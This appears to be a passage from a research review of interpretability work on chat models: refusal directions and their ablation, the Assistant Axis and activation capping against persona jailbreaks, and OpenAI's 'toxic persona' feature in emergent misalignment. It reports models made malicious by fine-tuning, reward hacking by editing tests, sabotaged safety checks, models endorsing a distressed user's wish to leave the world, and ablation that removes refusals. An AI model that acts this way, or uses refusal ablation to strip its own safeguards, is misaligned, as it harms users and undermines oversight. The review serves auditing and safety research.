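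The directions did change the reasons the models gave for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for questions that treat it as a person, the reason in every refusal they classified was its limits as a machine. With the direction for incomplete requests, the reason in 76 percent of refusals was that the request was unclear, and with the direction for crimes, it was safety or ethics in 88 percent. The pattern was less consistent in Llama 3 8B, where the direction for questions that treat the model as a person most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

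### How one control can have several representations

Removing directions gave a different result from adding them. In Gemma, ablating the direction for a single kind turned between 0 and 14 percent of refusals of harmful requests into answers, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81 percent into answers. In Llama, the figures were 14 to 39 percent for single kinds and 70 percent for the mixture. In Qwen, the results for single kinds varied much more, from 1 to 74 percent, and the figure for the mixture was 87 percent.

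Simple geometry can explain why adding any of these directions works while removing it often doesn't. Suppose the 11 directions are unit vectors, every pair has a cosine of 0.5, and $m$ is the direction of their average. The cosine between $m$ and each of them is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+10\times0.5}{11}}\approx0.74$$

Suppose the model refuses when its activation's component along $m$ is large enough. A push along any one of the 11 directions raises that component by 74 percent of the push's length, so a somewhat stronger push has the same effect on it as a push along $m$. If an activation lies along $m$, removing $m$ reduces the component to zero, but removing one of the 11 reduces it by only $0.74^2$, or about 55 percent. The remaining 45 percent may still be enough for a refusal.

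In this picture, one direction controls whether the model refuses. The parts of the 11 vectors at right angles to $m$ carry the reason for the refusal or its wording, so the model can represent refusal in several ways even though one direction controls it.

The sparse autoencoder analysis is consistent with this. Joad and colleagues scored each feature by the share of refused harmful requests on which it was active, minus the same share for answered harmless requests. A small set of features ranked highly across kinds of refusal, including features for harmful requests and illicit content. A larger set was specific to one or a few kinds, such as features for legal disclaimers or terse "I don't understand" replies. Weighted sums of the top features reproduced the original directions with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97. An update that only made a model more likely to refuse could therefore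 change dozens of features in a model diff, both shared and specific.

Some of the ablation evidence is hard to reconcile. Joad and colleagues write that removing the general safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse, while the other kinds of requests were still refused at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. They take this as evidence that refusal has further components. But they also report that removing the direction turned only 2 to 14 percent of harmful-request refusals into answers.

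Arditi and colleagues had already found large effects from one safety direction in the same Llama and Qwen chat models. They used 128 examples per side instead of 32 and chose the layer and token differently. Some of the apparent extra components may therefore come from imprecise directions. If a direction is off from the shared component by a moderate angle, removing it leaves part of that component in place, which looks the same as a second mechanism.

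### Does the direction measure harm or refusal?

The usual method for finding a refusal direction compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so the two sets differ in both harm and refusal. Joad and colleagues also computed a direction by comparing harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses with harmless ones that it answers. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.10, though they should have been similar if the usual direction mainly represented refusal.

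Noise is unlikely to explain such a low figure. When they computed each direction separately on two halves of the data, the two versions of the usual direction had a cosine of 0.92, and those of the second had 0.77. Both methods also subtract the same average, taken over the harmless requests that were answered, which tends to make the resulting directions more alike. An auditor who builds a direction in the usual way is probably measuring, in large part, the model's representation of how harmful a request is.

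*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the request and a separate one for refusal at the tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), the model still represented the request as harmful but answered it.

### What carries over from the base model

The findings above concern finished chat models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines which directions remain after post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. It compares three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct model after full post-training, and a Tulu model that other developers fine-tuned from the same base on example answers only.

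The direction for truthfulness, computed as the difference between true and false statements, was very similar in all three models. On six sets of statements, a classifier built from the base model's direction sorted the Instruct model's activations almost as well as one built from the Instruct model's own direction, with differences of −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points. Steering with the base model's direction also changed the chat models' true-or-false answers about as effectively as steering with their own.

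The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both chat models. Du and colleagues then tested whether a refusal direction from one version would work in another. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model and test | No change | Its own direction | Tulu direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, removal on harmful requests | 21 | 17 | – | – |
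| Base, addition on harmless requests | 1 | 59 | – | – |
| Tulu, removal on harmful requests | 99 | 79 | – | 99 |
| Tulu, addition on harmless requests | 1 | 100 | – | 85 |
| Instruct, removal on harmful requests | 98 | 1 | 36 | 95 |
| Instruct, addition on harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 98 | 8 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. This conclusion fits the Instruct model well. In the Tulu model, however, adding the base direction was sufficient to produce refusals on 85 percent of harmless requests, but the direction was not necessary for refusal, since removing it changed nothing.

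The Tulu model's own direction is hardly more necessary for refusal, since 79 percent of refusals remained after its removal. Either refusal in that model has several components, or the search found a poor direction. It seems odd that the same direction worked better in the Instruct model, where removing it cut refusals from 98 to 36 percent. Different developers trained these two models on different data, so their refusal directions share something that the base model's direction lacks.

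The comparison with truthfulness isn't entirely fair. The base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" mostly reflects how it represents harmful text. Du and colleagues also picked the most effective layer and token for each refusal direction and added each vector at its original length. If the base vector was shorter or came from another layer, that alone could make it transfer poorly.

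Refusal directions do seem to transfer from chat models to base models. Du and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Kissane and colleagues that found this. One plausible reading is that some direction in the base model can already trigger a refusal, and post-training makes harmful requests activate it. Post-training would then change the direction computed from harmful and harmless requests, even if the way that activating a direction leads to a refusal stayed the same.

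### Whether the training method matters

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) to refuse harmful requests. They trained each model in three ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The second used example answers that begin with written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third was ORPO, a form of preference training that uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

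In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were the most similar, though their cosine similarity fell from 0.8 to 0.72 over Gemma's late layers. Nguyen and colleagues compared directions layer by layer, so one of the doubts about the Llama comparison doesn't apply here. New samples of prompts gave nearly the same directions, except in Qwen's early and middle layers.

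They conclude that the training method, and not only the data, shapes refusal, but their design can't separate the two. Ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with reasoning both train the model to imitate example text, and differ only in that text. ORPO has a different objective, but it was also trained on different requests. It used 11,179 from a safety dataset, while the other methods used 20,000, of which 16,000 were ordinary instructions. The resampling varied the prompts but not the training runs, so it's unclear how much two runs of the same method would differ.

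The reasoning models in Gemma and Qwen raise a further problem because they begin their answers to both harmful and harmless requests with a block of reasoning. The refusal direction is usually measured at the end of the request, before this reasoning starts, when whether the model will refuse may not be determined yet. The direction could therefore look distinct there even if the eventual refusal worked the same way as in the other models.

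Nguyen and colleagues did find that different parts of the models matter, by copying activations from harmless requests into the processing of harmful ones. In Llama after ordinary fine-tuning, copying had the largest effect at an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After fine-tuning with reasoning, it had the largest effect at an MLP, a component that processes each token separately. The trained models therefore seem to produce refusals differently, but it is not yet clear whether the training objective caused this.

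Models with similar refusal directions can differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO produced the two most similar directions, yet the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 44 percent of adversarial prompts and the ORPO model to 3 percent. The two models were much closer in how often they refused harmless requests, at 36 and 32 percent, while the reasoning model refused under 1 percent.

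Steering at the same nominal strength can also affect models very differently. Steering towards refusal cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 36 to 17 percent in Gemma's reasoning model, but only from 32 to 31 percent in Qwen's.

### What one refusal reading shows after an update

Suppose an auditor keeps the old model's refusal direction and uses it to compare the average reading on harmful requests before and after an update. A clear drop is a good reason to test the new model's behaviour, but it may only mean that the direction has turned, as it did between base and Instruct. The auditor can check this by recomputing the direction in the new model, at the same layer and token, and measuring its angle to the old one.

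An unchanged reading is less reassuring, because refusal can weaken without changing it. In the earlier example, the model refuses if the activation's two entries add up to more than 5. Suppose an update changes the activation for a harmful request from $(3,4)$ to $(3,1)$. An auditor who reads only the first entry gets 3 both times, but the sum has fallen from 7 to 4, so the model no longer refuses. The reading can also stay high because the model still represents the request as harmful, even though the update has weakened that representation's effect on refusal.

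A safety direction also gives little information about other kinds of refusal, such as when the model admits it lacks the information to answer. If only one direction is used, one computed from a mixture of refusal kinds is probably better, because it controlled much more in all three of Joad and colleagues' models. Adding a second direction, computed from harmless requests that were wrongly refused, would help separate refusal from harm.

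None of these experiments followed a refusal direction through an ordinary update to a finished chat model, the case auditors meet most often. The closest is the transfer from the Tulu model to Meta's Instruct model, two chat models with the same base. The Tulu direction could still trigger refusal in the Instruct model almost every time. But with that direction removed, the Instruct model still refused 36 percent of harmful requests, compared with 1 percent when its own direction was removed. After an update, an old direction may therefore still trigger refusal but miss part of what the new model uses to refuse.

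## The Assistant Axis: how far a model is from its default character

A chat model's default character, usually called the Assistant, refuses harmful requests. Post-training gives this character many other habits, such as describing itself as an AI and answering in a calm, methodical tone. If whole characters also correspond to directions in the activations, measuring the activations along one direction could detect changes in many of these habits at once. Lu and colleagues searched for such a direction in three open chat models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

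### Vectors for traits and roles

A persona vector for a trait is the difference between a model's mean activations when it shows the trait and when it shows the opposite behaviour. Lu and colleagues computed vectors for 240 traits, such as calm and flippant, using Chen and colleagues' 2025 method. A language model first writes five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction to show the trait and one to show the opposite. The chat model answers the same questions under both, and a judge model scores from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer shows the trait. If the scores differ clearly, the two means are computed from the two sets of answers. Because the questions are the same for both sets, most of the topic's contribution cancels out.

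Roles have no obvious opposite, so the procedure for them has no second set of answers. Lu and colleagues used 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. For each role, they paired each of five instructions with each of 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. They included a question about how the model views people who take credit for others' work because a harsh character and a diplomatic one should answer it differently.

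A judge model then sorted the answers. An answer counted as full role-play if the model never mentioned being an AI, and as partial role-play if the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens of the full role-play answers and did the same separately for the partial ones, so a role could have up to two vectors. They dropped roles with too few usable answers, which left 377 to 463 vectors per model. They then computed the principal components of these vectors and called the result persona space.

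### What the number of components means

Explaining 70 percent of the variance among the role vectors takes 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. For the trait vectors, it takes 4 each in Gemma and Qwen and 7 in Llama.

The first component is nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans are at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at the other. The roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 between any two models. Later components are less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, while Gemma's runs from informal roles to systematic ones.

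Lu and colleagues also located the model's default answers in this space, scaling each component so that the two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. The default was within 0.03 of one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. They conclude that the first component roughly measures how similar a character is to the Assistant.

The 70 percent figure applies to vectors that the researchers built to differ in character. Each vector averages hundreds of answers to the same questions, which removes most other differences. On ordinary chat answers, the persona components explain only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance. The rest lies outside persona space, so an update could change a lot there, such as what the model knows or how it writes code, without changing any persona reading. The small number of components is therefore not evidence that persona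 explains most of an update.

The lower figure isn't an upper limit on persona's share of an update either, because it describes differences between texts in one model. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents the topic and the second the persona, and two answers give $(10,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$. The persona entry then explains 2/202, or 1 percent, of the variance. But if an update changes both activations by $(0,-3)$, all of the change is in the persona entry. To find persona's share of an update, researchers would have to run the old and new models on the same text and compare the activations, which Lu and colleagues did not do.

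### The axis and the effects of steering along it

The Assistant Axis is the average default activation minus the average role vector:

$$a=\bar h_{\rm default}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}h_r$$

Here $h_r$ is the vector for role $r$, and the sum includes only the $R$ vectors from full role-play. At the middle layer, the axis has a cosine above 0.71 with the first principal component in each model. A cosine of 0.71 means about half of the axis's squared length lies along that component, so the two are related but far from identical. In the older Llama 3.1 70B, the first component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference in means for other models.

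The judge counts a response as full role-play only if it never mentions being an AI, so the axis must partly separate text that mentions being an AI from text that doesn't. The steering experiments suggest that the axis also controls how readily a model takes on another character.

For the first experiment, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually played while still identifying as an AI. They asked questions such as "Who are you?" while steering at a middle layer. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on the role completely. As a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but when steered, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, while Llama took on human and nonhuman ones equally often. Stronger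 steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role.

The second experiment used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign a harmful persona and then ask a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3 to 88.5 percent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when given only the question. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers significantly. In most cases the models still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so the effect differs from that of a refusal direction. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly.

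Both experiments steered models away from the Assistant only when the prompt had already given them a role. They show that the axis controls how fully a model adopts a character the prompt gives it, but not that moving away from the Assistant end is enough to make a model malicious.

### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every answer, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only if its reading on the axis is too low:

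$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

The vector $v$ is the axis scaled to unit length, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the reading, and $\tau$ is the threshold. If $v=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\tau=4$, the activation $(2,1)$ has a reading of 2, so the formula adds $2v=(1.2,1.6)$, and the result $(3.2,2.6)$ has a reading of 4. The activation $(3,4)$ already has a reading of 5, so it stays the same.

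Despite its name, the operation sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls it a floor and reserves "cap" for a maximum.

Capping one layer wasn't enough, so Lu and colleagues capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, at every token. This cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent in its summary.

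The 60 percent reduction is relative to original rates between 65.3 and 88.5 percent, so 26 to 35 percent of jailbreaks still produce harmful answers. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these evaluations, so the reduction would probably be somewhat smaller on others. Many of the harmful answers seem to require a low reading on the axis, but clearly not all do.

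It is also unclear how often capping intervenes in normal use. Lu and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 answers and write that the average default answer lies at about the same point. If so, a sizeable share of ordinary Assistant answers falls below the threshold, and capping changes those too. The percentile is puzzling because most of the 912,000 answers came from prompts that asked for a role or a trait, and one would expect the default answer to have a higher reading than most of them. Lu and colleagues may have counted the percentile down from the Assistant end.

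### The axis in other languages

A threshold set for English doesn't suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. They used only 30 roles and 50 questions, but their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis, so finding the direction doesn't require the full set of prompts.

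Cosines between the English axis and the other languages' axes ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Sampling noise can't explain the Swahili result. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If both languages shared one true direction, noise would reduce the English-Swahili cosine only to about $\sqrt{0.969\times0.886}\approx0.93$.

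In all 30 other languages, the average default activation was below the English threshold, and it was generally lowest in languages with little text on the web. Capping calibrated on English would therefore alter the model's default state in all of them. A model could also appear to have moved away from its default character after an update only because it answered more often in Swahili. The choice of language mattered less for steering. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the Assistant, each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did.

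### Drift during a conversation

A model's reading on the Assistant Axis can also change without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another language model playing the user. The chat models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, and mostly stayed there when helping with writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved towards the role-playing end. This happened in all three chat models, with each of three models as the user.

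In one case, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen answered with appropriate caution and Llama suggested that the user seek contact with other people.

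The reading mostly follows the user's latest message rather than sliding gradually, as the word "drift" suggests. A regression on the meaning of that message alone explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the reading on the next answer, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change from the previous answer. Therapy-like conversations may lower the reading mainly because users keep sending messages that lower it, although each message also depends on what came before.

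The reading can recover for the same reason. When a jailbreak made Qwen play an information broker who helps with insider trading, its reading started low. After several requests for practical explanations, the reading returned to the Assistant's range. When then asked for help getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of its responses, though it had consistently given unethical information earlier.

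A comparison of two versions of a model must therefore use the same prompts for both. Even then, the new version might write different answers, which could affect the reading, so it is safer to run both on identical transcripts.

### Distance from the Assistant is not malice

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether the reading predicts harm. In the first turn, they assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked an unrelated question. In the second, they made a harmful request, such as asking for help with a ransomware attack. They generated 2,750 first turns and followed each with 440 different harmful requests.

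The lower the reading on the first answer, the more often the second answer was harmful. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so the reading accounted for only 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmfulness (the correlation squared). The role itself also mattered, since a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

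Suppose the default Assistant is at $(10,0)$, an angel at $(2,5)$ and a demon at $(2,-5)$, with the axis along the first entry. The angel and the demon both have a reading of 2, so we need a second direction to tell them apart. A reading near the Assistant's is more reassuring, because models with such readings very rarely gave harmful answers. But all of these characters came from prompts, and fine-tuning could make the Assistant itself harmful in some respect while it still sounds like a helpful consultant.

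The assistant axis would miss changes in how much a model defers to an authoritative source or agrees with the user. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), the directions for these two behaviours have cosines of at most 0.06 with the axis. An update that moved activations by 10 along either direction would therefore change their projection onto the axis by no more than 0.6.

### One change of character, many changed features

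A change of character can still involve many features. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared three situations in Gemma 3 4B: the default Assistant, four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and characters in stories the model wrote. They kept only the sparse autoencoder features that were consistently active and distinguished between these situations. This left 108 features at an early layer, 225 at a middle layer and 196 at a later one.

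They then steered with each feature separately. Some made the text more vivid, some changed its tone, and others introduced a subject such as animals or heavy machinery. A few made the model behave more like the Assistant. At the middle layer, the assigned personas shared 44 features with the Assistant, while story characters shared only 7. The assigned personas therefore seem to keep part of the Assistant and add features for tone and subject.

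Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate the detached Assistant from an immersed, theatrical way of writing, which they see as the counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. Gemma sometimes switched to this mode immediately when a user expressed strong emotion, while Llama 3.1 8B shifted to it gradually over several turns. If a training update changed a model's default character in the same way, a feature-by-feature comparison could list dozens of changes in tone and vocabulary that are all part of one shift. This is an extrapolation, because the changes in the study came from prompts, not training.

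### Does post-training move a model within an inherited space?

Lu and colleagues also looked for persona space in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version. The individual role vectors had similarities above 0.99, but these are less informative because the vectors are raw averages. A large part common to all roles could produce such high values even if the differences between roles had changed.

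Steering gave similar evidence. The researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base versions, then had those models complete phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more descriptions of supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer of religious or spiritual purposes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from early pretraining checkpoints still steer the finished chat model. It concludes that post-training inherits these directions and mainly adjusts how strongly the model expresses each trait.

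These results suggest that pretraining creates a space of characters and that post-training moves the model to one edge of it. The comparison with base Gemma spans Google's entire post-training, so it is more relevant to full updates than a comparison across a brief fine-tune would be. However, the base model was only reading answers written by the chat model, so the result shows that both versions distinguish the characters in a given text along similar directions. It doesn't show where the base model's own characters would lie, or how much of the change from post-training lies in persona space.

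Applying this to later updates takes a further inference, because Lu and colleagues measured roles and conversations in finished models and never compared a model before and after another fine-tune. They suggest that future work track how training data shifts a model's position on the axis. Of the four tests, their experiments bear on sufficiency and necessity within one model. They don't show how much of an update the axis accounts for, or whether harmless fine-tunes move a model just as far along it.

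An update might also change the space itself. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can both shift the Assistant towards a darker character and damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. If so, an axis from the old model might not measure the same thing in the new one.

The direction of movement may also depend on the training method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training LoRA adapters on insecure code moved Qwen2.5 models towards a misaligned character. Full fine-tuning moved the chat models slightly away from it, whether the code was insecure or secure.

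## The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

A reading on the Assistant Axis doesn't distinguish an angel from a demon, and Lu and colleagues tested only characters that came from prompts. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied a malicious character that came from training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and compared its features before and after. Steering towards feature #10, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the model more malicious, and steering away from it made the model less so.

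### Bad advice in one domain, malicious answers in others

Wang and colleagues used language models to write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. For each question they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They also used secure and insecure code. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set for fewer than 100 steps, updating all the weights.

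Each copy answered 44 open-ended prompts designed to measure misalignment, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused misalignment, while training on correct answers never did. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance listed robbing a bank first.

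Fine-tuning on bad advice made a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests, about as broadly malicious as it made the standard model. This makes it unlikely that bad advice works simply by weakening a model's refusal training. Even before fine-tuning, 7 percent of the helpful-only model's answers counted as misaligned, and about half of those recommended suicide to users with ordinary problems.

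A model can also become misaligned without malicious text to imitate. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a number and carries far less information than an example answer, but misalignment still appeared in many domains. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes described itself as another character, such as a "bad boy persona". The researchers suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had.

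### From 2.1 million features to ten

To look for that representation, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. It has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on each token. They then narrowed the features down in five steps:

1. Rank the features by how much their activation on the 44 prompts rose, averaged over nine copies, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. A feature's number is its rank.
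2. Keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these, using a push 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. Keep the 40 features that cause the most misalignment.
4. Try a range of strengths for each of the 40, and choose the highest that leaves at most 10 percent of answers incoherent.
5. Keep the ten features that cause the most misalignment at their chosen strengths, and check that steering away from them makes the misaligned copies less malicious.

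Feature #10 had the strongest effect, although nine features had risen more. Of the other nine features that remained, six concern sarcasm or related tones, such as #89 (sarcastic advice), #31 (satire) and #249 (understatement), and three concern fiction or narration. Some of the ten ranked far lower by size of rise, down to #573, so the size of a feature's rise poorly predicts its effect on behaviour.

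### What #10 responds to and what it does

In pretraining text, #10 is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the work, gives examples including a German pilot laughing about wartime attacks and a villain in fan fiction. In chats, the feature is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character, such as "Do Anything Now".

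Wang and colleagues tested whether #10 is linked to characters, using 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. A random persona jailbreak activated #10 more strongly than a random ordinary instruction 96 percent of the time, and more strongly than a random jailbreak without a persona 93 percent of the time. The feature therefore seems to represent more than harm in general, whereas the usual refusal direction may represent only that. But the persona jailbreaks describe a transgressive character in detail, so the test can't show whether #10 activates because the model is playing such a character or because it is reading about one.

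When the researchers added feature #10 to the original model, its answers resembled those of a comically evil character. Its response to a prompt offering a single wish was to wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Some steered answers were incoherent or stopped abruptly, and OpenAI acknowledges that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument". Subtracting #10 removed almost all misalignment from the copy trained on insecure code, but noticeably less from the one trained on bad legal advice.

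These experiments are good evidence that raising the feature is sufficient to produce malice, but weaker evidence that it is necessary. If training raises a reading from 1 to 3 and the researcher subtracts 5, the reading falls to −2, well below its starting value. Subtracting that much may suppress malice that had another cause. A closer test would return the reading to exactly 1. Experiments that add to the reading have the same problem, since Wang and colleagues chose the strengths by their effect on behaviour and coherence, not to match the rise caused by training.

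Another experiment suggests why training would raise #10. Adding this feature alone to the original model made it better at predicting the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset, and worse at predicting the answers in almost all the correct-advice datasets. Training to imitate wrong advice would therefore favour activating #10, which could make the model malicious as a side effect.

### Separating the models, and warning early

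Across these datasets, #10 rose more in every misaligned copy of GPT-4o than in any aligned one. A rise in the misaligned copies was likely, because the selection procedure picked features that had risen in nine of them. But the procedure didn't use the copies trained on correct answers, so #10 could have risen just as much in those. For the most relevant features, the average activation on a single prompt was often enough to tell the two groups apart. Prompts that elicit misbehaviour worked better than ordinary instructions.

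Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions, in sets of 6,000 examples. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. But #10 had already risen substantially at 5 percent, where the misalignment score on the 44 prompts was still zero, so the rise at that point can't be a by-product of the model's own malicious answers.

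This result is the basis for the proposed "early warning system", but the researchers compared separate models trained on different mixtures, not successive stages of one training run. They didn't show that a model with 5 percent bad data would become misaligned later. The evidence therefore supports using the reading to detect bad training data more than to forecast bad behaviour. In a wider set of tests, the rate of insecure code also rose slightly before broad misalignment appeared, so a behavioural test closer to the training task would have given some warning too.

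An experiment on reward hacking (cheating a flawed test to earn its reward) is more persuasive, because feature #10 pointed to a real problem that the main behavioural test had missed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tasks, such as changing the tests meant to check the code. The model scored zero on the behavioural test's 44 prompts. Yet compared with a copy trained on honest answers, it more often confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have, removed safety checks, and made up facts about recent events. Feature #10 also rose more than in the honest copy, though less than in the bad-advice copies.

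It did little to show what the problem was, though. Steering with #10 increased the sabotage of safety checks and the made-up facts, but not the false confidence about tools. A separate feature for deception was one of the features that most increased false confidence, and one for descriptions of crimes had the largest effect on sabotage.

Feature #10 can also fail to reveal misalignment. When the researchers fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o on harmless answers written by people, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original 7 percent, while its answers stayed coherent. The new misaligned answers were mostly of the same narrow kinds as before, such as the suicide recommendations. Feature #10 was not very active in models trained on human-written data, so an auditor relying on it would probably have missed the increase.

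### One feature doesn't explain every kind of misalignment

Wang and colleagues also used 179 prompts to profile each model across several kinds of misbehaviour. The profiles differed between training sets. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Training on subtly wrong advice led to fewer illegal recommendations and absurd answers than training on obviously wrong advice.

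Steering with #10 led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with the satire feature, #31, caused factual errors. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the features for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, and subtly wrong advice tended to activate the one for understatement. No model's profile matched that of any single feature.

The directions of the ten features are more similar to one another than those of random features, especially among the sarcastic ones, but they aren't identical. The 11 refusal directions had a similar geometry, which was compatible with a single control. A single control is less plausible here, because different features changed which kinds of misbehaviour occurred, not only how much. Still, the ten features aren't necessarily ten independent causes. The paper doesn't determine how many dimensions they span or report what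 share of the total activation change lies along #10.

### The assistant features that fall

Ranking features by how much they rise leaves out those that training suppresses. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, used the same dictionary to examine the 1,000 features that fell most, and steered the misaligned models towards each one. Steering towards several of these features restored good behaviour, and many of the most effective ones concern answering questions or giving advice.

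The most effective feature was #-1, which had fallen the most. Raising it brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model, with less than 1 percent of answers incoherent. Raising any of the other effective features made more answers incoherent. In chats, #-1 is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Steering towards it produces clear, neutral, practical advice, and steering away produces whimsical, abstract text. OpenAI therefore calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

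Many of these features caused only limited misalignment when lowered in the original model, whereas the toxic and sarcastic features affected misalignment in both directions. OpenAI concludes that the features that rise drive misalignment and the ones that fall protect against it.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives malicious answers only if its villain reading is above 3 and also above its assistant reading. The original model has an assistant reading of 4 and a villain reading of 1. Training on bad advice changes the assistant reading to 2 and the villain reading to 5, so the model becomes malicious. Raising the trained model's assistant reading to 6 stops the malice, but lowering the original model's assistant reading to 0 doesn't make it malicious, because its villain reading is still only 1. Changing the villain reading works in both directions, since raising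 it to 5 makes the original model malicious and lowering it to 1 makes the trained model harmless.

This fits the Assistant Axis experiments, in which steering away from the Assistant only slightly raised the rate of harmful answers. An auditor would then need at least two measurements, one for the assistant character and one for the malicious character. The recovery is weaker evidence that the fall in #-1 helped cause the misalignment, because steering strongly towards the default character at every token might correct many kinds of unusual behaviour.

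### A replication on four open models

GPT-4o's weights and dictionary are not public, and a feature number such as #10 means nothing outside that dictionary, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, using public dictionaries. They trained LoRA adapters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers, and matching adapters on harmless answers from the same domains. Models trained on the harmful answers gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 percent for those trained on the harmless ones.

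They also improved on the original ranking by subtracting the harmless fine-tune's activations instead of the original model's. This subtraction largely cancels the effect of the topic.

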